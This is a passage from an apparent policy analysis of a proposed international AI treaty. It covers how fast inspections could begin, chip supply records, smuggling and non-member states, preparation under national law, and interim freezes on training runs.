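But even two parties can take years to agree. The first major US–Soviet talks on limiting nuclear weapons began in 1969 and produced a treaty in 1972. START I then took nine years of intermittent negotiation. Its follow-up, START II, never took effect. Leaders might move faster if they were frightened enough, but Scher and colleagues acknowledged in late 2025 that the political will for their agreement did not yet exist.

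Distrust could also slow the body down after it opened. A challenge inspection would need the consent of the whole Executive Council, so the United States or China could veto an inspection of its own territory. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, a member has no right to refuse such an inspection. The two powers would continue to gather intelligence on each other, but knowing about a suspicious building would not give inspectors access to it, as the IAEA learned in North Korea. Either power could also stop routine inspections, as Russia did in August 2022 under New START, the successor to START I.

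The concentrated supply of chips is a better reason to expect a fast start. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* reports that many steps in making AI chips have only one to three manufacturers, while each type of controlled nuclear equipment has between 6 and 59. Inspectors could therefore use a few companies' sales records to list the main buyers before visiting any site. The IAEA had no comparable list for Iraq's secret programme.

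The list would have gaps in China, where the United States would most want assurance. Scher and colleagues estimate that smugglers had already brought between 100,000 and 1 million H100s into the country. China is also building its own chip industry, so records from Western suppliers will cover less of its stock over time. Ansari warns more generally that a few manufacturers may no longer dominate the market by the time the necessary monitoring hardware is ready.

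Taiwan, where most advanced AI chips are made, is another complication. It is not a party to the Non-Proliferation Treaty, but the IAEA inspects its nuclear sites under a three-way agreement with the United States. Scher and colleagues suggest a similar arrangement for chips. China, as a member of the Council, would have to accept this arrangement, which could mean another difficult negotiation.

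Scher and colleagues say national intelligence agencies could find the largest data centres within days or weeks. They expect relatively few sites to hold most of the world's chips, based on a statistical curve fitted to data on known AI supercomputers. Monitoring those sites would therefore quickly cover most of the total. Epoch AI's public search located only a small share of frontier chips, so the draft's plan for its first ten days depends heavily on how many more the intelligence agencies have found.

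Countries outside the agreement would be a problem even if the two powers cooperated fully. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke, 2026) considers a treaty that China and the NATO countries have signed but others have not. The fastest frontier data centre so far took around four months to build, so a country outside the treaty with enough chips could build one before the treaty body reached full coverage, even on the fast timetable.

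Finke assumes a cap set near the scale of current frontier training. Under the draft's much lower cap, an outsider might not need to build anything, because 1,000 H100s it already owned would be enough. The draft would ban members from selling chips to outsiders, which would limit how many more an outsider could get but would not remove the ones it had. It would also allow sanctions, sabotage and, as a last resort, military strikes.

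Scher and colleagues think that without global enforcement, the next closest country would catch up with the United States and China, probably within a couple of years. An agreement between those two countries alone could start sooner, but it would therefore have to bring in other countries before the middle timetable reached full coverage.

### Preparation before a treaty

Governments could do much of the practical work under national law while diplomats were still negotiating. Scher and colleagues recommend that before the agreement takes effect, governments:

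- track all domestic clusters above 1,000 H100s, and share the locations of the largest with each other
- train the people who will move and monitor chips
- prepare secure buildings for chips from small clusters
- encourage companies to install cameras and limits on data flow in advance, so that inspectors only have to check them.

The United States would also need laws to make private companies declare their chips and, in some cases, move them. Passing these laws before ratification would avoid the main cause of the OPCW's three-year wait to enter American chemical plants. Scher and colleagues suggest that the government could take control of chips through its constitutional power to acquire private property, but it would have to compensate the owners.

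Inspectors could practise on willing companies. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* proposes building on the existing network of government AI testing bodies, starting with shared evaluations and later trying out data centre inspections. It also proposes a registry with a unique identifier for each advanced chip, followed by random audits. Baker and colleagues add that outside experts should try to defeat new verification devices before governments rely on them. The draft does not provide for a preparatory commission to coordinate this work, but it could easily include one.

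In the middle case, if preparation cut declarations and monitoring to their fast times, the total would fall only from 114 months to 105. Full coverage would still take 24 months from entry into force, because the search for hidden chips would then be the slowest step. The total would fall further if intelligence agencies had already found most of the hidden chips.

Preparation would matter more in a sudden crisis, because if leaders agreed on a treaty within weeks, the body would not have a long ratification period to train inspectors. A government that had already trained inspectors and built a registry could start checking large sites almost immediately.

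### What a freeze could hold in the meantime

Two rules in the draft would limit the damage if the technical body was not ready. Owners would have to switch off any chips whose use it could not adequately verify, and factories would have to stop making AI chips until it could track their output. Delays would cost chip owners and manufacturers money, giving them a strong reason to let inspectors in.

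Both rules would apply only from entry into force. Before then, the United States and China would need a separate political agreement to freeze training. The easiest freeze to verify would be a complete shutdown of large data centres, because inspectors could monitor electricity use or heat from outside. But a shutdown would stop useful services that run on existing models, so Scher and Thiergart consider it suitable only for emergencies or short transitions.

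A freeze on new training runs would be less costly, but it would need observers at the sites. How much it achieved would depend on the smallest site it covered. If it covered every site above 10,000 H100s, a site just below that size could still complete a run of 10^26 operations, the threshold in the American bills, in about four months. If it covered every site above 1,000 H100s, the same run would take more than three years at any site it left out. Developers could shorten that by linking several sites, if they could overcome the slow connections between them.

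Even a fairly poorly enforced freeze could hold back the largest new models, though it could not enforce the draft's cap of 10^24. To cover sites of 1,000 H100s, governments would have to rely on sales records and companies' own reports, because satellites reliably find only sites about ten times as large.

Governments would also have to decide how long the freeze should last. For a full agreement, Finke recommends a fixed first period, during which a new organisation works out the conditions for relaxing the limits. A fixed period would suit an interim freeze too, since nobody could dispute when it ended. But companies could spend the time preparing to resume training as soon as the freeze ended.

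A two-year freeze would last just long enough for the treaty to take effect on the fast timetable. On the middle timetable, governments would have to renew the freeze three times, and either side could refuse each time.
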